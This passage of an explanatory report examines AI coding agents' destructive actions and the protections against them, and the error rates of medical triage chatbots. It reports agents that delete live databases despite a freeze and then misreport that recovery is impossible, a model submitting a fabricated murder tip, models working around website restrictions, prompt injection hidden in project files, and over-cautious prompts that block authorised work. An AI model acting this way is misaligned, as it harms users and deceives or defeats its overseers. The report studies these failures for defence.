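Do and colleagues also gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a list of rules based on common failures, including a rule to inspect the relevant files first. The average violation rate went from 12.8 to 13.0 percent in one scaffold and from 18.2 to 17.0 percent in OpenHands. Giving the agent narrower tools, chosen for each task, worked much better and lowered the averages to 6.1 and 12.3 percent. One tool, for example, could edit only a single function, so using it couldn't damage the rest of the file. But the agents in OpenHands still had the ordinary file editor and the command line, and sometimes used those instead.

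### Harm in working projects

*SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 716 tasks in which a careless agent could do damage. Each task gives the agent a reasonable request in a realistic project sealed off from the outside world. In 289 tasks, an attacker has hidden instructions in a project file or a tool's output. In 186, there is no attacker, but the agent can choose between a safe method and a risky shortcut, such as resetting a whole database when a small change would do. In the remaining 241, something in the project, such as a comment or a README, warns that carrying out the request there would be unsafe.

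The testers checked each agent's commands and their effects against lists of harmful patterns. A language model could add violations that the patterns missed, but couldn't remove any they caught. The table gives the share of runs with a harmful violation, excluding runs where the agent did no harm only because it failed or refused needlessly.

| Model | Hidden instructions | Risky shortcuts | Warnings in the project | All tasks |
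|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43.7% | 60.2% | 63.1% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.0% | 60.6% | 66.5% | 63.9% |
| GLM-5 | 63.7% | 66.3% | 83.4% | 71.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.3% | 75.9% | 91.9% | 84.7% |

Opus 4.6 had the lowest overall rate of the 13 models. Counting the excluded runs, it did harm in about 47 percent of runs, completed the task safely in 31 percent, and failed or refused in the rest. The models' ranking changed little when the researchers repeated 100 of the tasks in two other scaffolds.

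These rates are high partly because every task in the test contains a hazard. If only one in 100 ordinary jobs contained one, a 54.7 percent rate would mean harm in about one job in 180. The test also counts recommending an unsafe action as a violation, and the harms vary in severity.

Better obedience would prevent only some of this harm. Hu and colleagues traced 47.7 percent of the harmful runs to the agent misunderstanding the task and about a quarter to it following an attacker's instructions. Even an obedient agent won't apply a rule about live databases if it doesn't realise it is working on one.

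Newer models appear to do better. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an unofficial digest of Anthropic's own tests, reports that Claude Mythos Preview failed 0.8 percent of the time in one test of destructive actions, compared with 25.0 percent for the older Claude Opus 4.5. In another test, where the testers supplied the beginning of the model's output, Mythos Preview acted destructively 18 to 25 percent of the time, compared with 40 to 48 percent for Opus 4.6. The digest also reports that Anthropic's monitoring found models getting around restrictions in fewer than 0.01 percent of completions, but most completions presumably had no restriction to get around.

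So the rate for the same model can be under 1 percent or over 20 percent, depending on how much pressure the test puts on it. *SABER* and *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* both predate the models of autumn 2026.

### Deleted databases and a false murder tip

The best-known deletion involved Replit's coding agent in July 2025. By his own account, the software investor Jason Lemkin had declared a code freeze, which barred the agent from changing anything without permission. The agent still deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, and then wrongly reported that the data could not be recovered. Lemkin restored it. Replit later promised to separate customers' development databases from their live ones automatically, which would have kept the agent from reaching live data even if it broke the freeze.

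A backup helps only if the agent can't delete it too. Do and colleagues mention reports of agents erasing entire live databases and their backups within seconds. They cite a 2026 Business Insider article in which a startup's founder said the agent in Cursor, a code editor, had deleted the company's database and caused chaos for its customers. They don't say what instructions the agent had. Regardless, running it from an account that couldn't delete the database would have prevented the loss, and keeping a backup under a separate account would have limited it.

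Sometimes the instruction itself is the problem. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a failure that Microsoft's security testers recorded, in which a user asked an agent to "get rid of" one record and it deleted the whole table. A limit of one deleted record per command would have helped, but a rule against unauthorised deletion might not have, because the agent could have treated the user's request as authorisation.

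In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed several incidents in which its models had acted on real websites in ways it hadn't intended. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) dates the most widely reported one to 18 July. Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages as part of an automated test. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), the model reached a public site that collects information on unsolved killings. It submitted a made-up tip from someone who might have seen a person "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description.

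According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions barred the model from signing in to websites, opening accounts, giving personal details, buying things and making "destructive" submissions, but did not ban submitting forms altogether. Whether the model disobeyed depends on whether a false murder tip is "destructive". Under a strict reading of the list, this run would count as compliant.

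The tip did little harm because the police system marked it as spam and nobody investigated it. But the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the submission "unacceptable". A form is also hard to take back once someone has acted on it. Running the test on saved copies of web pages or blocking outgoing forms would have prevented the submission.

Other models in the same disclosure exploited software flaws on outside servers and worked around restrictions to reach data available only for a fee. The models treated barriers that website owners had set up as obstacles to the task. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

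Lemkin's agent broke a clear prohibition, while the list in Anthropic's test had a gap. Raising the compliance rate would help only with the first problem. An allow-list, which permits certain actions and blocks everything else, addresses both problems because nobody has to foresee every harmful action.

### Two requirements for one agent

The same coding agent can therefore need two quite different standards. For style and workflow rules, a compliance rate is enough, because people and software can catch most violations before they matter.

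Suppose a code change by the agent saves a developer 30 minutes, 20 such rules apply to it, and each violation takes five minutes to fix in review. At 70 percent compliance, the agent violates six rules, and fixing the violations takes all 30 minutes saved. At the mean rate that Voria and colleagues measured, it would violate eight, and the fixes would take 40 minutes, more than the agent saved. If software can automatically correct violations of 12 of the rules, the reviewer has about three violations left to fix at the same rate, and the agent saves about 14 minutes. At 95 percent compliance without such software, fixes would take five minutes per change. If the reviewer misses a violation, the code is left untidy, but someone can tidy it later.

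Irreversible actions need a different approach. The earlier limit for deleting live data was 0.2 percent of the occasions when an agent has the chance. That was for a company with 1,000 developers whose agents together have 10,000 such chances a year, where 5 percent of deletions are beyond repair and the company tolerates one permanent loss a year. An agent that deletes live data on 1 percent of these occasions does so at five times the limit.

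The company could look for a better model, but it can also limit the damage from violations. For example, a permission setting might block 99 percent of attempted deletions, and separate backups might cut the share of deletions that are permanent from 5 to 0.5 percent.

| Protection | Forbidden deletions a year | Permanent losses a year |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 100 | 5 |
| Instruction and backups | 100 | 0.5 |
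| Instruction and permission setting | 1 | 0.05 |
| All three | 1 | 0.005 |

Backups alone bring the permanent losses within the limit, but the company would still have 100 deletions to repair every year, each of which might take its service offline. The permission setting prevents nearly all of these deletions. With both protections, even an agent that tried to delete the data at every opportunity would cause only one permanent loss every two years. Because the agent's obedience then has little effect on the risk of permanent loss, the company has to test the protections but doesn't have to run thousands of trials to prove a very low violation rate.

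These figures hold only if the protections fail independently. If the same password opens both the database and the backups, an agent that gets past the first protection also gets past the second.

### Permissions, backups and approvals

Permissions work best when they restrict the account the agent uses. If that account can read the live database but not change it, the agent can't delete data from it, whether it misunderstood its task, ignored a rule or obeyed an attacker. A ban on one command is weaker, because an agent can often get the same result with another. The agents that avoided the special tools in OpenHands got the same result with ordinary file edits.

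Backups limit the damage from a deletion but don't prevent it. A company that makes a copy every hour can still lose up to an hour of data, and it needs time to restore the rest. It also has to practise restoring, since a backup that has never been tested may not work. Backups can't undo a leaked password, a payment or a false tip to the police.

An approval step makes the agent wait for a person's consent before it acts. It suits actions such as deleting an old database, which are sometimes legitimate and so shouldn't be banned outright. But people stop reading requests if there are too many, and experienced users of Claude Code often approve everything automatically. A system that asked only about the 0.8 percent of actions that Anthropic judged irreversible would interrupt about once in 125 actions, but someone would have to decide in advance which actions those are.

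Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested whether approval rules work better outside the model than in its prompt. They ran seven models on 144 simulated tasks in personnel administration and computer operations. In 120 of the tasks, the agent lacked something it needed, such as an employee's identity, confirmation that an earlier step had worked, or the user's authority. In the other 24, the user had supplied what the agent needed, so the correct action was to proceed.

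Each model worked under three conditions: with no special rules, with a prompt telling it to pause when something was missing, and with a checkpoint in the scaffold that examined each action before it ran. In the checkpoint, ordinary code tested whether all the required information was there, and a separate language model judged whether the user had approved the action. In the next table, the first figure in each pair is the share of hazardous tasks where the system stopped or paused, and the second is the share of authorised tasks it completed.

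| Model | No special rules | Rules in the prompt | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% / 79% | 83% / 4% | 90% / 92% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 68% / 71% | 78% / 79% | 90% / 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% / 29% | 76% / 8% | 90% / 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% / 46% | 82% / 63% | 91% / 92% |

The prompt made every model more cautious, but it made some too cautious to be useful. GPT-4o completed only one of the 24 authorised tasks because it kept asking for confirmation the user had already given. The checkpoint blocked more of the hazardous actions for all seven models and let most of the authorised work through.

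The second figures are rough because they come from only 24 authorised tasks, so a single task shifts the result by about four points. A checkpoint that stops 90 percent of attempts is also not nearly reliable enough for irreversible actions. In the example above, it would still let through ten forbidden deletions a year. The researchers attribute some of the shortfall to agents that declined a task without reaching the checkpoint, so the real protection may be somewhat better. But part of the checkpoint is a language model, which can misjudge whether the user agreed.

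### What the restrictions cost

Restrictions also stop agents from doing legitimate work. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in 12 models from mid-2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. The researchers' employer, Accomplish AI, paid for the study. Each model attempted 89 command-line tasks three times, first with full control of the computer and then under tighter limits. Under the strictest policy, the agent had an ordinary user account, could write only to a few folders and could reach only 205 approved internet domains. The operating system enforced these limits, and nobody told the agent about them.

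All 12 models succeeded less often and cost more under the strictest policy, but in very different proportions.

| Model | Change in success rate | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | −7.1 points | +167% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −18.0 points | +16% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −18.3 points | +21% |

Grok 4.5's average cost per task rose from 52 cents to $1.39, a large percentage increase but still much less than the cost of a developer's time to redo a failed task. For most companies, the drop in successful tasks will probably matter more than the extra cost.

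The strictest policy made seven of the 89 tasks impossible by forbidding something they required. Excluding those tasks, success rates fell by 2.4 to 13.5 points. The agents seldom gave up when the policy blocked them. Most of the additional failures ran out of time, and most of the rest ended with a wrong solution. In two tasks examined more closely, almost all the extra cost came from agents working around the obstacle, for example by building a tool from its source code when they couldn't download it. These workarounds stayed within the rules, but the same persistence is dangerous if a restriction can be bypassed, so Davidovich and colleagues tried to bypass their own restrictions before each run.

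A company can predict much of the drop in success rate before it runs an agent, by checking whether its usual way of doing a task still works under the proposed policy. On the 50 tasks where the benchmark's standard solution still worked under the strictest policy, the success rate fell only from 73.8 to 71.8 percent. On another 32, where the standard solution no longer worked but a different one did, it fell from 70.3 to 54.5 percent. A company can run this check on its own routine jobs and loosen the limits that block ordinary work.

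Davidovich and colleagues tested a broad lockdown rather than the narrow rules that a company needs most. Few ordinary jobs involve deleting live data, so denying an agent that power should affect few of them. Telling the agent about its limits might reduce the disruption further, since it wouldn't have to discover them by trial and error. The study measured only how much the restrictions hindered the agent's work, not how much harm they prevent.

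### Whether companies let agents act alone

Some companies have become more cautious about letting agents change live systems. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on two surveys by the technology publication VentureBeat. In July 2026, 75 percent of respondents whose organisations use autonomous agents said they already allowed some changes to live systems based on automated tests alone, or were preparing to within a year. In August the figure was 56 percent, and only 32 percent already allowed such changes, limited to agents or changes they considered low-risk. The share who expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20 to 42 percent.

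The August survey had 140 respondents, about 118 of them from organisations that use autonomous agents. They were VentureBeat readers and panel members, and the July respondents were different people. More of the August respondents had the final say over buying AI, but that doesn't explain the drop, because the share fell even further among such people, from 88 to 61 percent. Two self-selected samples a month apart can't show that companies in general have changed their minds, and the survey doesn't establish why the share fell.

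The respondents had reason to doubt their tests. Among those whose organisations test AI systems before release, 61 percent said that at least one agent or AI feature had passed in the previous year and then caused a failure that customers noticed. Plumb also reports that 30 percent expected reliability spending to grow most in human review, compared with 26 percent for monitoring live systems and 21 percent for automated tests. Human review will catch more if the company reserves it for changes that cannot be undone.

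## Medical triage: missed emergencies and needless alarms

Besides under-triaging patients, a triage chatbot can over-triage them by sending them to more urgent care than they need. A single accuracy figure gives both errors equal weight, even though under-triage can be fatal and over-triage usually wastes only time and money.

### What accuracy hides

Suppose 2 percent of conversations concern an emergency. In 10,000 conversations, 200 people need emergency care and 9,800 don't. The table compares four imaginary chatbots on whether they recommend emergency care.

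| Chatbot | Accuracy | Emergencies missed | Other patients sent to emergency care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never recommends emergency care | 98% | 200 of 200 | none |
| Always recommends it | 2% | none | 9,800 of 9,800 |
| Cautious | 90.2% | 1 of 200 | 980 of 9,800 |
| Balanced | 98.9% | 10 of 200 | 98 of 9,800 |

The chatbot that never recommends emergency care is useless, but it scores nearly eight points higher than the cautious chatbot, which misses only one emergency.

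Accuracy also changes with the mix of cases. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026) gave chatbots short written cases, half of which were emergencies. They point out that a rule of always recommending emergency care would score 50 percent on their test and miss no emergencies. In the table above, the same rule scores 2 percent.

Even a rate of under-triage can mislead if it is calculated over all visits instead of only those by critically ill patients. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, studied 5.3 million visits to 21 emergency departments in California, where nurses sort patients into five levels of urgency. The nurses under-triaged 3.3 percent of all visits, but they gave a middle or low priority to 34.1 percent of the patients who turned out to be critically ill.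 The overall rate is low mainly because few patients are critically ill.

### Judgement and obedience

The instruction "Show the crisis line when the user mentions suicide" requires almost no medical judgement, but "Send emergencies to emergency care" requires a lot. A chatbot that mistakes a severe asthma attack for a moderate one and recommends a doctor's appointment has followed the second instruction as far as it understood the case, so stating the instruction more firmly wouldn't help.

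When a model tells a patient with an emergency to wait, a tester can often find out whether it misjudged the case or failed to follow its instructions by having it rate the urgency before it gives advice. A mild rating means the model misjudged the case, while an emergency rating followed by advice to wait means it failed to follow its instructions. The two failures need different remedies. Software outside the model can search messages for mentions of suicide and display the crisis line itself, but no check this simple can recognise every emergency.

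Choosing the model that follows instructions best can mean choosing one that is worse at judging urgency. Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, gave seven models the records of 39,375 patients at a Greek hospital. The prompt asked for an urgency level, a clinic from a fixed list and a prediction of whether the hospital would admit the patient, in that order. GPT-5 in its Thinking mode broke the format least often, in 2.1 percent of outputs, but its agreement with the doctors on urgency was 0.26, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. DeepSeek v3.1 broke the format most often, in 9.6 percent of outputs, but had the highest agreement, at 0.47.

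### The ChatGPT Health study

The widely reported finding that ChatGPT Health missed about half of emergencies comes from a test in January 2026, days after the product's launch. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, wrote 30 medical scenarios, each with and without findings such as blood tests. They ran each of the resulting 60 vignettes in 16 versions, for 960 responses. The versions varied the patient's race and sex, whether someone had made a misleading remark such as "it's nothing serious", and whether the patient faced an obstacle such as poor insurance. The chatbot had to choose one of four levels:

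- A: stay at home and watch the symptoms
- B: book an appointment for the coming weeks
- C: get medical attention within 24 to 48 hours
- D: head for an emergency department now

Three physicians had agreed on the right answers beforehand, using clinical guidelines. The main results come from the half of the vignettes in which only one level was right. ChatGPT Health under-triaged the patient in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52 percent), choosing C in all 33. It over-triaged the patient in 83 of 128 responses to nonurgent cases (65 percent). Most of these errors were one level too high, recommending a scheduled appointment, and none sent the patient to an emergency department.

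The 64 emergency responses came from only four vignettes, each about either a worsening asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate test of four textbook emergencies (stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta), ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses. The measured error rate therefore depends heavily on which emergencies it includes.

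| Emergencies included | Responses | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma and ketoacidosis | 64 | 52% |
| Ketoacidosis only | 32 | 16% |
| Asthma, ketoacidosis and the textbook four | 192 | 17% |
| Ketoacidosis and the textbook four | 160 | 3% |

None of these figures estimates how often the product misses emergencies in real use, because the researchers didn't choose conditions to match the emergencies users bring. The study does show that ChatGPT Health recognised emergencies with well-known symptoms but did badly when the danger lay in how the illness was likely to progress. The product made an error of judgement in one asthma response, noting that a raised carbon dioxide level was an early sign of failing breathing but then reassuring the patient that this didn't prove immediate respiratory failure.

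ChatGPT Health was also inconsistent. When the ketoacidosis vignette included laboratory results, it chose the emergency department in 11 of the 16 versions, although the medical facts were the same in all of them. In borderline cases, a misleading remark from a friend or relative raised the share of changed recommendations from 3 percent to 13 percent, though nearly all of the new answers were still acceptable.

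The missing crisis messages are closer to a failure to follow a rule. ChatGPT Health can display a banner that links to a suicide helpline. The study tested 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts, each in 16 versions, and the banner appeared for only four of the vignettes. It appeared in all 16 versions for a man who had thought about taking a lot of pills, but in none when the vignette added that his blood tests were normal. It also appeared more reliably for a patient who had no method in mind than for patients who did. Whether each missing banner broke an instruction depends on the rule OpenAI had set, but no sensible rule would make the banner depend on a normal blood test. Of the failures in the study, this is the one a developer could most easily fix with ordinary software.

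### The dispute over forced choices

Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera replied that the test had caused much of the failure. The prompt made the chatbot choose a letter, rely only on the message and ask no questions, while a real user can write freely and answer follow-up questions. In their first version, they attributed the failure to the format rather than the models' ability. The revised paper, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), makes the narrower claim that both affect the measured failure.

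The evidence for the original claim came from an asthma case that the researchers wrote and gave to five models 25 times in each format. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care four times when it had to choose a letter and 25 times when it could answer freely. Gemini 3 Flash went from six to 25, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from none to 25. Two Claude models correctly recommended emergency care every time in both formats.

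The researchers then ran the original 60 vignettes on six models and got the opposite result. The next table covers the same four emergency vignettes as the 52 percent figure.

| How the models received and answered the case | Under-triaged |
|---|---|
| Original prompt, with a forced letter | 17% |
| Original wording, free answer | 35% |
| Rewritten in a patient's words, free answer | 50% |
| Rewritten in a patient's words, forced letter | 21% |

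Forcing a choice therefore caused failures in one experiment and removed them in the other. Much of the difference came from how the graders converted free answers into letters. Every free answer that counted as under-triage told the patient to see a doctor the same day or gave similarly urgent advice, but the scale has no option between C ("within 24 to 48 hours") and "now", so the graders recorded C. Many of the answers were also conditional. For suspected ketoacidosis, the models typically told the patient to check glucose and ketones at once, and to go to the emergency department if they were high or the patient couldn't check them. Across all 60 vignettes, 60 percent of free answers made more urgent care depend on information the model didn't have.

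The reply doesn't show that ChatGPT Health triages emergencies reliably, because the researchers never tested it. It wasn't available in Australia, where they work, so they used other models through a programming interface. The original data show that ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of the four emergency vignettes in their plain versions, so the other models' 17 percent isn't obviously better. The format also can't explain the asthma case without test results, because all six models usually under-triaged it in every format. The reply suggests that the label may be wrong, since a physician who reviewed the answers thought that a patient who could still speak in full sentences didn't clearly need the emergency department. One physician's opinion against three who used guidelines doesn't settle whether the label is wrong, but it leaves the largest part of the 52 percent in doubt.

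Both papers are most useful for what they imply about testing. A company should decide whether "get seen today" counts as a miss, and for which illnesses, before it sets a limit on under-triage. It should also test the product as released, using the free-form answers its users will read.

### Later studies and longer conversations

Three later studies found lower rates of missed emergencies, but the results vary by specialty. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026), the chatbots had to choose from fixed answers to psychiatric vignettes, and they under-triaged emergencies in 23 of 415 responses. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues, 2026), lung specialists graded open-ended answers without knowing which model had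 written them. Cai and colleagues also allowed open-ended answers, in Chinese, and submitted each vignette three times.

| Study and model | Different emergency cases | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Weilnhammer and colleagues, 15 chatbots together | 28 | 5.5% |
| Xiao and colleagues, ChatGPT-5.5 | 50 | 8% |
| Xiao and colleagues, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50 | 16% |
| Xiao and colleagues, Grok 4.1 | 50 | 22% |
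| Cai and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 | 25 | 6.7% |
| Cai and colleagues, Kimi 3.0 | 25 | 1.3% |
| Cai and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol and three others | 25 | 0% |

The zeros are encouraging but weak evidence, because by the rule of three, missing none of 25 different emergencies is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 12 percent. Averages over repeated runs can also hide emergencies that a model misses only some of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 failed to recommend emergency care in 6.7 percent of its responses to emergencies, but at least one of its three responses failed to do so for three of the 25 emergencies, or 12 percent.

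In the psychiatric study, 97 percent of the chatbots' errors were over-triage. When they missed an emergency, they often identified severe deterioration but recommended care within 24 to 48 hours because the patient wasn't actively suicidal or violent. They reported high confidence in all 23 of these wrong answers, so passing low-confidence cases to a nurse wouldn't have caught the missed emergencies.

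Most of these tests use a single, complete message. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) instead gave 11 models the patient's details in stages and recorded whether each model asked for more information, reassured the patient or recommended care. At stages where the models should have asked for more information, they did so in only a third of answers, even when the prompt told them to be brief, safe and focused on what to do next, and many answers recommended care too early.

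Users can also talk a chatbot out of the right answer. Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues (2026), in *SIM-UT*, tested three health chatbots that operate on WhatsApp in India, South Africa and Kenya, using simulated patients who wrote up to ten messages. The chatbots first recognised emergencies, then backed down when the patient played down the symptoms without adding any medical information. One agreed that a baby's reduced movements at 32 weeks of pregnancy could be normal, because the mother thought babies sleep a lot. Mittal works for the company behind the testing method, which has an interest in finding such failures. Still, the examples show failures that more medical knowledge wouldn't have prevented, since the chatbots had already judged the cases correctly. A rule that only new medical facts may lower the urgency might have stopped them from backing down.

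### Real patients and what they do with advice

There is little evidence from real patients. In the Greek study, the best model chose the same urgency level as the doctors for about 62 percent of patients, and the models generally rated cases as more urgent than the doctors did. The models dated from 2025 and read records written by hospital staff, so the result is weak evidence of how well a model would triage a worried person typing at home. The study also treated the doctors' ratings as correct, although doctors make triage errors too.

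In *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (2026), Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues searched for studies of automated triage with real patients up to November 2025. Only four of more than 2,000 records qualified, and all four tested older tools that used fixed rules or decision trees, not language models. Under-triage ranged from 2 to 17.2 percent and over-triage from 8 to 29 percent, partly because the studies defined the errors differently. The study with the 2 percent rate counted only missed urgent cases that might have led to harm. No study followed patients long enough to learn whether bad advice had hurt them.

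A correct recommendation helps only if the patient understands and acts on it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 people in Britain to decide what to do in medical scenarios. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly a web search or their own knowledge. The models chose the right level of care 56 percent of the time on average when they were given the full scenario without a human user. People using the models did so at most 44 percent of the time, no better than the control group.

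In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important information, and only seven of those users supplied more later. Two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Some users also ignored correct suggestions.

People who receive a clear recommendation don't always follow it either. In one study that Alamoudi and colleagues reviewed, 53 percent of people whom a Covid-19 tool sent to emergency care did not go within 48 hours. In another, 60 percent of over-triaged users intended to follow the advice. If only 47 percent of people with a real emergency went when told to, cutting under-triage from 5 to 0.5 percent would raise the share who reach hospital from 44.7 to 46.8 percent. Persuading 60 percent to go would raise it to 57 percent, even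 with 5 percent under-triage. Some of the 53 percent probably had no emergency, so the true effect is smaller, but clear and convincing advice could matter as much as a lower miss rate.

### Where the 5 percent standard comes from

Medicine has one well-known pair of limits for triage errors: at most 5 percent under-triage and 25 to 35 percent over-triage. The limits come from trauma care, where ambulance crews decide which injured patients need a trauma centre. The American College of Surgeons' *Resources for Optimal Care of the Injured Patient* (2014) gives priority to reducing under-triage because delay can cause preventable deaths, while over-triage does the patient little medical harm but burdens trauma centres.

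The limits are a professional consensus and have changed over time. A 2010 document from the Eastern Association for the Surgery of Trauma gives the earlier limits as 5 to 10 percent under-triage and 30 to 50 percent over-triage. The 2014 manual prefaces its over-triage range with "most agree". It also gives an alternative under-triage limit of 1 percent or less for regions that count only patients who went to the wrong hospital and then died of potentially preventable causes. *Development and external validation of a novel prediction model* reports that the Dutch Health Care Institute allows 10 percent under-triage and that no trauma system covering all hospitals in a region has met either country's limit.

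Results from individual countries support this. *The Norwegian national trauma registry* reports that trauma teams failed to meet 24 percent of severely injured patients in 2023. According to *Trauma undertriage at a University Hospital in North Norway*, a hospital in Tromsø cut its rate from 32 percent in 2006 to 15 percent in more recent years, which is still three times the American limit. In the United States, emergency departments under-triaged more than a third of major trauma patients, and *Undertriage of major trauma patients in the US emergency departments* (2014) calculates that the leading trauma centres would need 51.5 percent more capacity to take them all. A Swiss centre described in *Simple modification of trauma mechanism alarm criteria published for the TraumaNetwork DGU®* missed both limits, with 20 percent under-triage and 76 percent over-triage.

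A standard that hospitals rarely meet can still be a useful goal, but applying it to a chatbot raises two problems. The first is that the surgeons measure over-triage as a share of the patients sent to a trauma centre, not of those who didn't need to go. Emergencies are rare among a chatbot's users, so even a low rate of false alarms can account for a large share of the patients it sends to emergency care. The balanced chatbot in the first table sends only 1 percent of patients without an emergency, yet they make up 34 percent of everyone it sends, just inside the limit. For the cautious chatbot, that share is 83 percent.

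One method in the surgeons' manual calculates under-triage by dividing the number of missed patients by the number of all patients who did not get the highest level of response. By that method, a chatbot that never recommended emergency care would pass with an under-triage rate of 2 percent. A company that adopts the 5 percent limit should therefore state that it means 5 percent of emergencies.

The same rate of under-triage could also lead to more deaths with a chatbot than with an ambulance crew. An injured person whom an ambulance takes to the wrong hospital still has doctors who can arrange a transfer, whereas someone whom a chatbot wrongly tells to wait may be at home alone.

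### How often people get triage wrong

Doctors and nurses also miss emergencies, but published rates differ so much in what they measure that they can't provide one human benchmark.

| Who decided | Under-triage | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses in Californian emergency departments | 34.1% | critically ill patients |
| The same nurses | 3.3% | all visits |
| Nurses by telephone | 3.7% | calls |
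| General practitioners by telephone | 7.3% | calls |
| Two-stage telephone triage in England | 1.7% | all patients |
| Dutch out-of-hours centres | 41% | calls from simulated patients |

*Safety, efficiency and health-related quality of telephone triage* is the source of the rates for nurses and general practitioners on the telephone, and it counted only errors that mattered clinically. The nurses under-triaged half as often as the general practitioners but over-triaged twice as often. The English figure, from *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care*, counts patients whose later hospital care suggested that the telephone service might have underestimated the urgency. In the Dutch study, *Quality of clinical aspects of call handling*, actors telephoned 17 centres, none of which noticed that the calls were tests. The actors presented cases of low or moderate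 urgency, which call handlers are known to judge less well than obvious emergencies.

Comparing the 34.1 percent directly with a chatbot's 8 percent on vignettes would be unfair to the nurses. Sax and colleagues judged them by what happened afterwards, including some deterioration nobody could have foreseen. A vignette, however, contains the facts needed for the right answer. Emergency department staff can also notice if an under-triaged patient's condition changes, because the patient is already there.

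Experts also disagree about vignettes. When 50 clinicians rated the psychiatric cases, pairs of them chose the same level for a case only 63 percent of the time. So some of a chatbot's errors near the boundary between two levels are on cases where clinicians would disagree. A fair comparison would give nurses and the chatbot the same patients and the same questions to ask, and grade both against what happened to those patients.

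### A nurse, a web search or no care

The rule that a new system should be at least as safe as the one it replaces is hard to apply to a public chatbot. Some of its users would otherwise have called a nurse, while others would have searched the web or asked nobody. Hua and colleagues cite a 2026 poll in which 32 percent of American adults had used AI for health information in the past year. Of those, 41 percent said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a professional. They also cite a study of half a million Microsoft Copilot conversations, in which questions about personal symptoms increased in the evening and at night, when many doctors' offices are closed.

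An average over these groups can hide harm to one of them. Suppose half of the users with an emergency would have called a nurse line that misses 5 percent of emergencies. The other half would have asked nobody, and 20 percent of that half would have stayed at home. Without the chatbot, 12.5 percent of all these emergencies go without care. A chatbot that misses 10 percent lowers the overall rate but doubles the risk for people who would have called the nurse line. The operator could reduce that harm by referring users to a nurse line whenever one is open.

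In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji, who directs a centre for diagnostic research in San Francisco, advises patients not to use public chatbots for triage at all. He argues that human clinicians still do better with real patients. His advice is good for anyone who can reach a clinician quickly. For someone who can't, the alternative is often a web search, and the trial by Bean and colleagues found no difference between the two in how well people chose their level of care. Newer models may do better, but testing this needs another trial with people, because Bean and colleagues found that neither exam questions nor simulated patients predicted how well people did with a model.

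### Deriving a limit for each error

The tolerable number of deaths determines the limit on under-triage. Under the earlier assumptions, that limit was 0.5 percent of emergencies, a tenth of the surgeons' 5 percent. The balanced chatbot would meet the surgeons' figures and still cause about ten deaths per million users a year instead of one. None of the vignette studies includes enough emergencies to show that a model meets the 0.5 percent limit.

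The limit on over-triage follows from how many needless visits emergency departments can absorb. Let K be that number per year, N the number of conversations, s the share that are emergencies, and a the share of patients who follow the advice. The chatbot may send other patients to emergency care at a rate of at most

K / (N × (1 − s) × a).

Suppose there are a million conversations, 2 percent of them emergencies, and 60 percent of patients follow the advice. If hospitals can absorb 10,000 needless visits, the false-alarm rate can be at most 10,000 / (1,000,000 × 0.98 × 0.6), or 1.7 percent. The cautious chatbot's rate of 10 percent would cause 58,800 needless visits.

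A company might prefer to combine the two errors in one score, weighted by cost. If preventing a death is worth £2 million and a missed emergency kills 1 percent of the time, each miss costs £20,000 on average. If a needless visit costs £200, one miss is equivalent to 100 needless visits. The score would let a chatbot make up for each additional missed emergency by sparing 100 other people a trip. A limit on the risk to each patient would rule out that exchange. The weights are also uncertain. Hua and colleagues cite research linking crowded emergency departments to delays and worse outcomes. If crowding caused one death for every 5,000 needless visits, each visit would cost £600 instead of £200, and one miss would be equivalent to only 33 needless visits.

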